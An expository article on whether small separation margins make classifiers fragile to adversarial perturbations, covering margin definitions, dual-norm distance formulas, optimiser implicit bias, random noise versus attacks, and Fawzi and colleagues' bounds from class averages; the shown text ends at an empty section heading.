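# Does a small separation margin make a classifier fragile? Discriminant directions and adversarial perturbations

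## What the question asks: classes, directions, margins and perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Many classifiers that do very well on ordinary inputs return a different label after a small change to the input chosen to have that effect. The study of this weakness is called adversarial robustness. One natural geometric explanation is that the classes lie close together, so a small change can move an input across the boundary between them. Whether this explanation holds depends on what "close together" means, which can be defined in several ways even for four points in the plane.

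Let class A consist of the points (−0.1, −5) and (−0.1, −6), and class B of the points (0.1, 5) and (0.1, 6). One classifier labels a point A if its first coordinate is negative and B otherwise, so its boundary is the vertical line through the origin. Another applies the same rule to the second coordinate, so its boundary is the horizontal line through the origin. Both classifiers label all four points correctly.

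The two classifiers differ greatly in how far an attacker must move a point to fool them. An attacker can fool the first classifier on (−0.1, −5) by moving the point 0.11 to the right, to (0.01, −5). The classifier then labels it B, although it is still about 10 from the nearest member of B. To fool the second classifier, the attacker has to move the same point up by 5, which is half the distance to the other class.

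### Separation, measured four ways

Both rules are linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant b. The sign of the total, w·x + b, gives the label. The inputs with a total of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in the plane and a flat surface in more dimensions. The list of weights w is a direction at right angles to the boundary. It is (1, 0) for the vertical line and (0, 1) for the horizontal one. A *discriminant direction* is a direction along which the classes differ and which a classifier uses to tell them apart.

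The *directional gap* is the distance between the two classes after projecting every point onto a single direction. On the horizontal axis, every point of A lies at −0.1 and every point of B at 0.1, so the gap is 0.2. On the vertical axis, A runs from −6 to −5 and B from 5 to 6, so the gap is 10. The horizontal axis still separates the classes perfectly, despite its smaller gap. It is also Fisher's discriminant here, the direction that maximises the squared difference of class means relative to the spread within the classes.

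The *class distance* is the smallest distance between any two points of different classes in the full input space, and it does not depend on the classifier. In the example it is √(0.2² + 10²), or about 10.002.

The *input margin* does depend on the classifier. It is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and for a linear boundary a short formula gives it exactly. With the vertical boundary all four points have an input margin of 0.1; with the horizontal boundary the margins are 5 and 6. To summarise a set of margins, the support vector machine, a classical method for choosing a boundary, uses the smallest margin over the training points, whereas Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use the average. The horizontal boundary scores 5 by the first measure and 5.5 by the second.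 Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give a misclassified input a margin of zero, since the classifier is already wrong there, while Fawzi and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest change of label whether or not the input is classified correctly. The two conventions agree on correctly classified inputs. A classifier that labels every input "A" has no boundary to cross, yet it gets half the points wrong, so a large margin doesn't prove that a classifier is good.

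A neural network passes the input through a series of layers and ends with one score per class, so the margin can also be measured inside the network or at its output. The *feature-space margin* is the distance to the decision boundary in an internal representation or in the scores. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025), for example, defines a "logit margin" as the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others, and distinguishes it from the input margin. The two margins have different units. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 also multiplies the logit margin by 1,000, but it doesn't change any predicted label or input margin.

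### Perturbations and their size

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier change its decision. The *perturbation radius*, ε, is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. For example, moving a point by (0.3, 0.4) is a change of 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

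The choice of norm matters for images, though it hardly does in two dimensions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, sets the radius for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 radius but is about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ radius permits. Each radius therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the norm and the radius as part of the definition of an adversarial example, and adds that neither norm perfectly models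 human perception.

Croce and colleagues take their values for the perturbation radius ε from earlier literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the radius. Ding and colleagues call the choice of ε arbitrary in general, and they cite work in which changes within the usual radii turned out to be visible.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly after the worst perturbation within the radius. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the input alone is one of the attacker's options. For the four points it looks like this, in either norm:

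| Perturbation radius | Vertical boundary | Horizontal boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

Computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible, and the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. Instead, evaluators run strong attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower the count.

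Whether a margin is small depends on the perturbation radius. A margin of 0.1 is harmless if the attacker's radius is 0.05, but a margin of 5 is small if the radius is 7. Storing pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies both the margins and the radius by 255, so it neither helps nor hinders the attacker.

Stretching a single axis, however, can change which boundary has the larger margin. If the first coordinate of the four points were measured in units a hundred times smaller, −0.1 would become −10, and the vertical boundary would have the larger margin. Both norms give a unit of change in one coordinate the same weight as a unit in any other, so whoever uses them has to judge whether that makes sense for the inputs.

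The margin and the radius also have to be measured in the same norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.03, allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Some of those changes may well cross the boundary when the ℓ2 margin is 1, even though 1 is much larger than 0.03.

### Discovery in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They set up the search as an optimisation problem: given an image and a wrong label, find the change with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network output that label, subject to every pixel staying within its legal range. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel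 scale from 0 to 1. The altered pictures looked like the originals, and AlexNet labelled every one that they printed an ostrich. (Ding and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues alongside this one for the discovery.)

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations of the same size. One of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on only 4.3% of those images. Moving an image this far in almost any direction doesn't cause an error, so ordinary testing would hardly ever reveal the problem.

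The same experiments included plain linear classifiers, and those were vulnerable too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built their explanation on this fact. If a linear score has n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by εmn. The ℓ∞ size of the change is ε regardless of n, but its effect on the score grows with n. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, and used this idea to derive a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes how the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) responds to each pixel, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε at 0.25, which leaves the digits legible to people,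 the attack produced an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% on a neural network.

The attack works, but the explanation for it is disputed. Many networks compute a function made up of linear pieces, and the linear explanation requires an image and its attacked version to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This counts against the literal form of the assumption, but networks may still be close enough to linear, on average, for small effects to add up. In 2025, Brooks and colleagues wrote that the exact reason for the vulnerability was unknown.

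A remedy came with the same early work. *Adversarial training* means training on inputs that someone has perturbed to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues gave attacked and clean images equal weight during training, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its general form. Write L for the loss, θ for the network's parameters, y for the true label and S for the set of permitted changes. Training then looks for the θ that minimises

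E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner part by taking many small gradient steps and returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it.

### The claim under test

The claim is that a small separation margin makes a classifier fragile, meaning that its robust accuracy at the stated radius falls far below its ordinary accuracy. The closest published version comes from Fawzi and colleagues, who conclude that in tasks with small "distinguishability" no classifier from the families they study is robust, however accurate it is. For linear classifiers, distinguishability is the distance between the two class averages, which is about 11 for the four points. Goodfellow and colleagues start from the opposite case. They expect that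 if the classes are well separated, a classifier should give the same label to two inputs that differ by less than the precision of the sensor, or 1/255 for an ordinary digital image. They do not define "well separated", though class distance is the obvious reading.

If "margin" means *input margin*, the claim that a small margin makes a classifier fragile is nearly true by definition. An input margin of 0.1 means that some change barely longer than 0.1 flips the label, so any attacker with a larger radius succeeds on that input. The more interesting question is why the margin is small, and in particular whether the data force it to be small or the training procedure produced a smaller margin than the data allow.

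If "margin" means *directional gap*, the claim is about the data and one chosen direction, not the classifier. The gap of 0.2 along the horizontal axis exists whichever boundary we draw, but only the vertical boundary depends on it. This version of the claim therefore needs an extra premise, that the classifier relies on the narrow direction. For a network with thousands of input coordinates, we have to establish how heavily it does.

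*Class distance* gives the broadest version of the claim, because it depends only on the data and would apply to every accurate classifier. One could check its premise without training anything, by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class and comparing that distance with ε. But class distance cannot explain a difference between two classifiers on the same data, since it is the same for both, as in the example, where it is 10.002 for both boundaries.

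If the small quantity is a *feature-space margin*, the claim compares a distance inside the network with a radius in the input, so it must account for how much the network stretches distances between the two. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on this constant for each layer of AlexNet. Small bounds guarantee that small perturbations cannot change the output much, but large bounds do not establish that adversarial examples exist.

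## Linear classifiers, where the margin is the smallest successful perturbation

The input margin of a linear classifier can be calculated in whichever norm limits the attacker. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the distance from a point to a plane. Other norms require using the dual norm, and the same classifier can seem much more or less fragile under them.

### The distance formula

Take an input x with a positive score, f(x) = w·x + b. After an attacker adds a change δ, the score is

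w·(x + δ) + b = f(x) + w·δ.

To flip the label, the attacker has to bring w·δ down to −f(x) or below. How large δ must be depends on how far a change of size 1 can move the score. That amount is the *dual norm* of w:

‖w‖⋆ = the maximum of w·u over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1.

A change of size r can lower the score by at most r‖w‖⋆, and a change in the best direction lowers it by exactly that much. The attacker therefore reaches the boundary when r‖w‖⋆ equals f(x). The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers negative scores, so the input margin is

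|f(x)| / ‖w‖⋆.

A change of exactly this size puts the input on the boundary, and any longer change in the same direction crosses it.

Among vectors u of unit ℓ2 norm, w·u is largest when u points along w, where it equals ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

In the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate of u can independently take any value between −1 and 1. Setting each coordinate to the sign of its weight maximizes w·u, which then equals the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The smallest change that flips the classification therefore moves every coordinate by |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, in the direction that pushes the score towards zero.

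A third norm, ℓ1, measures a change by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The dual norm of the weight vector is its largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with that weight.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10. The ℓ2 margin is 10/5 = 2, and the attacker changes x by (−1.2, −1.6). The ℓ∞ margin is 10/7, about 1.43, and the attacker lowers both coordinates by that amount. The ℓ1 margin is 10/4 = 2.5, and the attacker lowers only the second coordinate.

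For a linear classifier, an input is fragile exactly when its margin is small. Given w and b, we can therefore compute robust accuracy without running an attack, by counting the correctly classified inputs with a margin above ε. Rescaling w and b changes the scores but not the margins, so the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states the condition for a small successful perturbation as a ratio, with |w·x| far smaller than ‖w‖.

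The textbook also covers changes to the true label, which the formula leaves out. A perturbation that changes the classifier's label causes an error only if the true label stays the same. If the true labels also follow a linear rule, an attacker can cross only the classifier's boundary when the input is closer to it than to the true boundary. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, the attacker can do this even when the true boundary is closer, because moving the input straight towards one boundary brings it little closer to the other. In the four-point example, if the vertical coordinate determined a point's true label, moving the point to the right would never change that label.

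The fast gradient sign method finds the worst ℓ∞ perturbation exactly for a linear classifier, but only approximately for a neural network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression (a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, so nearly every digit the model had labelled correctly had an ℓ∞ margin of 0.25 or less.

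Adversarial training simplifies in the same way. With the true label y written as +1 or −1, the worst attack within ε reduces y·f(x) to y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, so the trainer can put this expression directly into the loss instead of searching for perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, unlike an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖₁, this loss can stop shrinking the weights when the margins are good, because it flattens out once a prediction is confident enough.

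### One boundary, two verdicts

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images has 3,072 inputs. If w is scaled to Euclidean length 1, an image with an ℓ2 margin of 1 also has a score of 1. If exactly k weights are nonzero and all k have the same magnitude, each has magnitude 1/√k, their absolute values sum to √k, and the ℓ∞ margin is 1/√k.

| Coordinates in use | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | Label safe at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 (0.0314)? |
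| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 1 | 0.0316 | Barely |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 | No |

All four classifiers have the same ℓ2 margin, and all are safe against an attacker with the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Against an attacker with the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the classifier that uses a single coordinate is safe, because changing its output would require turning that pixel from black to white. The one that uses every coordinate fails when each pixel value changes by less than five steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The top and bottom rows are the extremes, because with n inputs the ℓ∞ margin always lies between the ℓ2 margin divided by √n and the ℓ2 margin itself. The ℓ2 margin would have to exceed 1.74 to guarantee safety at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for any choice of weights.

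The margin therefore has to be measured in the attacker's norm, and the right norm depends on the inputs. Fawzi and colleagues think ℓ∞ suits handwritten digits because nearly all their pixels are black or white, so a limit on the change to each pixel stops an attacker from redrawing a 3 as a 7. Their counterexample uses pale grey pictures of a basketball, a football and an umbrella, in which each pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two pictures. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.11 would let an attacker replace the basketball with the umbrella, whereas an ℓ2 ball of the same volume around the basketball excludes both other pictures.

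### Which margin training maximises

Training determines the weights and therefore the ranking of the margins. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that, for linear classifiers, the choice of optimiser alone can determine which norm's margin ends up largest.

They start from a definition in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that have to hold up under the worst disturbance in a given set. A *maximally robust* classifier labels every training point correctly after any change of size up to ε, for the largest possible ε. When a flat boundary can separate the training data, this is the classifier with the largest minimum margin. It is also the classifier with the smallest weights, once w and b are rescaled so that the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training points is 1. The smallest margin is then 1/‖w‖⋆,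 so maximising it means minimising ‖w‖⋆.

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly maximise the margin. If the inputs have more coordinates than there are training points, infinitely many linear classifiers separate the data, and the training loss can approach zero along any of them. The optimiser's update rule determines which one training approaches. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, and their direction converges to that of a classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, which keeps the sum of the absolute weights low and maximises the ℓ∞ margin. Sign gradient descent changes every weight by the same amount, which keeps the largest absolute weight low and maximises the ℓ1 margin.

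The opening example is simple enough that we can work out where each optimiser ends up. The table gives the smallest margin over the four points.

| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient descent | (0.02, 1) | 5.002 | 5.001 | 4.904 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 5.1 | 3.606 | 2.55 |

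Each optimiser achieves the largest margin of the three in its own norm. Sign gradient descent gains 2% in ℓ1 margin but loses almost half of the available ℓ∞ margin. None of the three finds a boundary close to the vertical one, which has a margin of 0.1.

The theorem assumes separable data, an exponential loss and sufficiently small steps, and it describes the limit as training continues forever. It covers only the training points, so a new input may lie closer to the boundary. In simulations on separable synthetic data, Faghri and colleagues found the predicted pattern, and the differences between optimisers widened as the number of dimensions per training point grew. They also found that a very small penalty on the size of the weights has the same effect as the matching optimiser, and that architecture affects which margin gradient descent maximises. A two-layer convolutional network without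 nonlinearities still computes a linear function, but gradient descent then maximises the margin against changes with bounded Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the waves that make up the change) instead of the ℓ2 margin.

Faghri and colleagues conclude that linear models are not inherently weak, though the data limit how robust they can be. Fawzi and colleagues derive one such limit from the distance between the class averages. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) found that the optimiser and the architecture can still significantly affect a linear model's robustness under adversarial training, where the training loss already includes the attack.

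### Support vector machines as robust optimisation

When no flat boundary separates the training data, there is no positive minimum margin to maximise. The support vector machine then minimises

c‖w‖ + the sum of max(1 − y·f(x), 0) over the training points.

The sum is the *hinge loss*, which is positive for every point that is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Textbooks usually present the penalty c‖w‖ as a guard against overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it also equals the most an attacker can increase the hinge loss by moving the training points a total distance of c. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss under this attack, with no penalty, therefore gives the same classifier as minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus the penalty.

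The proof again uses the dual norm, written ‖w‖ here. Moving a point by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r‖w‖, so moves that add up to c raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. Because the data are not separable, at least one point is on the wrong side. Its loss is already positive, so moving it alone by c in the worst direction raises the total by exactly c‖w‖. As before, the penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures the moves, so a penalty on ‖w‖₁, for example, protects against an attacker whose moves are measured in ℓ∞.

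This attacker is much weaker than the one in the definition of robust accuracy, who may move every input by ε. With 1,000 training points and c = 5, Xu and colleagues' attacker can move one point by 5 or all of them by 0.005. If every point could move by the full c, the penalty could grow by a factor as large as the number of points, which they consider far too conservative. A well-regularised support vector machine is therefore robust to perturbations of the training points with a limited total size, but the size of its penalty does not certify any particular radius.

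### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation fits the same formula. For n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn, which equals ε‖w‖₁, so the ℓ∞ margin is |f(x)|/(mn). They compare the effect to accidental steganography, because the model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when the image contains other, much stronger signals.

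The attacker's push grows with n, but the margin shrinks only if the score grows more slowly. Suppose every weight equals m, and every pixel is 0.1 above the neutral value in one class and 0.1 below it in the other. The score is then 0.1mn and the ℓ∞ margin is 0.1, however many pixels the image has. Now suppose that only 100 of 3,072 pixels differ between the classes, by 0.5 either way, and that the rest contribute nothing to the score on average but still have weight m. The score is 50m, the push is 3,072εm, and the typical margin drops to about 0.016, half of the usual radius. If the other 2,972 weights were zero, the margin would be 0.5.

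High dimension makes a linear classifier fragile when the classifier gives weight to inputs that add little to its score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* calls high dimension a potential cause of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, but argues that high dimension is not needed for adversarial examples to occur.

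### Why random noise misses the weakness

An attack moves the input directly along w, while a random change is mostly perpendicular to w. A random change of length r in n dimensions typically has a component of about r/√n along any fixed direction, because its squared length is spread roughly evenly over n components.

If the classifier that weights all 3,072 inputs equally gives an image a score of 1, an attack that shifts each input by 8/255 in the worst direction moves the score by 1.74, well past the boundary. If each input instead shifts up or down with equal probability, nearly all of the shifts cancel. The change in score then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, which puts the boundary 32 standard deviations away.

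Training on noisy inputs does little to protect a classifier from attack, for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of size ε to the digits during training and then attacked the network. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% without noise.

Fawzi and colleagues turned the comparison into a theorem. Fix a small probability q. For each input, take the longest random change that flips the label with probability at most q, and average these lengths over the data. For any linear classifier with d inputs and any q below 1/12, this average exceeds the average ℓ2 margin by a factor between

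√d / √(2 ln(2/q)) and √d / √(1 − 12q).

The theorem assumes a flat boundary and noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, with both the noise and the adversarial perturbation measured in ℓ2. It assumes almost nothing about the data, because the comparison holds separately at each input. With d = 2,500 and q = 0.01, the classifier tolerates random perturbations at least 15 times as long as the adversarial one. A normal approximation gives a factor of about 21.

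In their experiments with linear support vector machines on images scaled to length 1, the average margin was 0.08 for handwritten 4s against 5s and 0.04 for aeroplanes against cars. The classifiers tolerated noise of length 0.97 and 0.94, nearly as long as the images. These lengths are about 12 and 24 times the margins, as the normal approximation predicts for 784 and 3,072 pixels.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out what this means for testing. If an input lies at a distance h from a flat boundary, and a tester adds noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, the chance that one draw flips the label is at most

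½(1 − h²/r²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 input dimensions and random noise ten times as long as the margin, the chance that a single draw changes the classification is about one in ten million. The number of draws a tester needs to find such a change grows exponentially with the dimension.

Image networks are less extreme. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked them successfully on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. Changes up to five times as long as the attack flipped the label of 2.6% of the images, and changes up to ten times as long flipped 41%. If the boundaries were flat and the attacks had found the true margins, that 41% would be at most 0.02%. So the boundaries curve towards the images, the attacks overestimated the margins, or both. On ImageNet, whose pictures have about 150,000 inputs, changes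 up to ten times as long flipped only 2.5% for one standard network and 1.4% for another. On CIFAR-10, training with large random noise again barely reduced the susceptibility to attacks, and it lowered accuracy considerably.

Sutton and colleagues use their *two half-balls model* to isolate the role of the gap between the classes. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half and pull the halves apart, keeping the flat faces parallel, until the faces are 2g apart. Each class is a uniform sample from one half, and the boundary is the plane midway between the faces. The classifier makes no errors, every input margin is at least g, and the directional gap across the boundary is 2g. In high dimensions, nearly all of a half-ball's volume lies close to its flat face, so nearly all margins are only slightly above g.

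Suppose the gap is 0.2, as it is along the horizontal axis of the four points, and the data have 3,072 dimensions. Under Sutton and colleagues' bounds, an attack of length 0.2 succeeds on all but at most one input in five million. Random noise of length up to 1, five times the length of the attack, flips a label with probability at most one in twenty million. Someone who tested the classifier only with random noise would therefore conclude that it is extremely stable.

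If the gap closes, noise starts to reveal the classifier's fragility. The inputs then lie around 1/√n from the boundary, and noise of length r moves them around r/√n towards it or away from it. Both distances shrink at the same rate as the dimension n grows, so the chance of a flip settles at a constant. Sutton and colleagues prove that this constant is above zero, and a normal approximation gives arctan(r)/π, or one in four for noise of length 1. With a fixed gap, the movement towards or away from the boundary still shrinks but the distance to the boundary does not, so flips become rarer as the dimension grows.

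These results assume uniform sampling from the half-balls, a flat boundary, and noise whose ℓ2 length stays fixed as the dimension grows. Noise with a fixed size per pixel gets longer as pixels are added, so its effect across the boundary need not shrink. Under these assumptions, a non-zero gap protects against every perturbation shorter than g. Just beyond g, it offers almost no protection against an attacker, and random testing will hardly ever reveal that limit.

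## Limits set by the distance between class averages

The margin formula measures the fragility of one linear classifier. Fawzi and colleagues used it to prove a limit on all linear classifiers, whatever algorithm trained them. They based their conclusion about tasks with small distinguishability (a short distance between the class averages) on this limit.

### The linear limit and its proof

Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that no input has an ℓ2 length above M, and that the classifier has no constant term, so its score is f(x) = w·x. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the class averages and R for the error rate. Then, in the ℓ2 norm,

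average input margin ≤ ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ + 2MR.

The first term depends only on the data. The second has to be there because an inaccurate classifier can have very large margins.

The averages of the four points in the opening example are (−0.1, −5.5) and (0.1, 5.5), about 11.002 apart. An error-free linear classifier can therefore have an average margin of at most 5.501. The horizontal boundary has an average margin of 5.5, very close to this limit, while the vertical one has 0.1. A linear classifier can thus be fragile even when the averages are far enough apart to allow a robust one.

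If the classifier makes no errors, every score has the same sign as its label, so the average of |f(x)| is half the average score of the positive class minus half the average score of the negative class. Because f is linear, the average score of a class is the score of its average. The average of |f(x)| is therefore ½w·(μ₊ − μ₋), and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the average margin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is at most ‖w‖‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, so the average margin is at most ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖.

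The average margin of an error-free linear classifier equals half the gap between the class averages, measured along w. For the vertical boundary, that gap is 0.2, which gives the margin of 0.1. The calculation is exact until the last step, which uses Cauchy–Schwarz to replace the gap along w with the full distance between the averages. The two are equal only if w points from one average to the other.

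The second term accounts for misclassified inputs. Each one contributes −|f(x)| to the calculation instead of |f(x)|, which lowers the total by 2|f(x)|. If f has no constant term, |f(x)| is at most M‖w‖, so correcting for a share R of misclassified inputs raises the limit by at most 2MR. A constant term can double the largest possible |f(x)|, which makes the correction 4MR. If one class is more common than the other, the general theorem weights the averages by class frequency and adds M times the difference in frequency.

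The argument also applies to an attacker limited in ℓ∞. The dual norm ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖, and the limit for an error-free classifier becomes half the largest difference between the class averages in any single coordinate.

### Lines with a faint offset

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with square images of d pixels. Each image has a single line, brighter than the background by 1, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They then add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A person would sort the images by the direction of the line and not notice the offset.

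A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line. Without the offset, both classes average out to the same uniform grey, and no flat boundary can separate two classes with the same average. With the offset, a linear classifier can add up all the pixels and compare the total with √d. This classifier is always right, and every image lies √d·a from its boundary. No error-free linear classifier can have a larger average margin, because that margin is at most half the distance between the class averages. The averages differ by 2a in each of the d pixels, so they are 2√d·a apart.

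With a = 0.1/√d, the margin is 0.1 at any image size. On an image of 100 by 100 pixels, the attacker needs to change each pixel by only 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. But on a 5-by-5 image, the nearest image of the other class is 2.84 away, 28 times the margin. Fawzi and colleagues enumerated every way a linear classifier can split the ten 5-by-5 images, and found the theorem's limit reasonably close to the true maximum even for classifiers that make errors.

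For 2-by-2 images they give a classifier that does use direction. Number the pixels x₁ and x₂ down the left column and x₃ and x₄ down the right. The score is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

Each bracket is the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels, so the offset cancels. The two differences have the same sign for a vertical line, which gives a score of 1, and opposite signs for a horizontal line, which gives −1. The attacker has to bring one of the differences to zero, and the smallest change that does this darkens one pixel by ½ and brightens the opposite one by ½. Its length is 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever a is. If the left column was lit, the result is an image halfway between a vertical line on the left and a horizontal line at the top.

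The linear classifier's margin on the same images is 0.1, a seventh as large, although both classifiers label every image correctly.

### The quadratic limit

A quadratic classifier scores an input x by xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of pairs of coordinates, with weights given by the symmetric matrix A. Two classes with identical averages can still differ in these products. In the 2-by-2 images, for example, the two pixels of the left column are often bright together in the vertical class but never in the horizontal class.

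The limit for quadratic classifiers accordingly replaces the class averages with the matrices C₊ and C₋, whose entries are the average products xᵢxⱼ within each class. For equally common classes it is

average input margin ≤ 2√(K‖½C₊ − ½C₋‖∗ + 2KM²R).

Here ‖·‖∗ is the *nuclear norm*, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues. The theorem requires A to have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and K is the maximum allowed ratio, in either direction, between the sizes of the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues. (The published formula has M where the proof requires M², which makes no difference for inputs scaled to length 1.) The proof follows the linear one, except that a quadratic score can grow with the square of the distance to the boundary, so converting scores into distances takes a square root.

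This limit is much weaker than the linear one. For the 2-by-2 images with a = 0.05, it is 2.19, but images of opposite classes are only 1.43 apart. An error-free classifier's margin at an image can never exceed the distance to an image of the other class, so the limit of 2.19 adds no constraint. The formula therefore allows a robust quadratic classifier, and the explicit score above proves that one exists.

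### Handwritten digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues compared the linear support vector machines that tolerated so much random noise with versions that had a polynomial boundary and versions that used a *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, which scores an input by its similarity to training examples. A smaller kernel width lets the boundary bend more sharply. Fawzi and colleagues made this comparison on both the handwritten 4s and 5s and the photographs of aeroplanes and cars. For the digits, they used 2,000 training and 1,000 test images, each shifted at random by up to three pixels and scaled to length 1.

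| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: average margin | Photographs: test error | Photographs: average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class is 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. The linear classifier's margin on digits is about a ninth of that distance, and the altered digits look almost unchanged.

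Half the distance between the class averages is 0.14 for the digits. All four nonlinear classifiers have larger average margins than this, and therefore larger than any error-free linear classifier could have on this task. The best of them, the narrow RBF machine, has four times the margin of the linear classifier and a fourteenth of its test error. The nonlinear margins could be overestimates, because the search for the smallest perturbation may miss it when the boundary is curved.

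On the photographs, the more flexible quadratic classifier made fewer errors than the linear one but had a slightly smaller margin. The limit for quadratic classifiers is 0.87, more than twice the average distance to the nearest image of the other class, so it can't explain the small margin. Fawzi and colleagues suggest either a more flexible family of classifiers or a better training algorithm. They think a better algorithm could work because the limit allows a much larger margin.

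### How far the linear limit reaches

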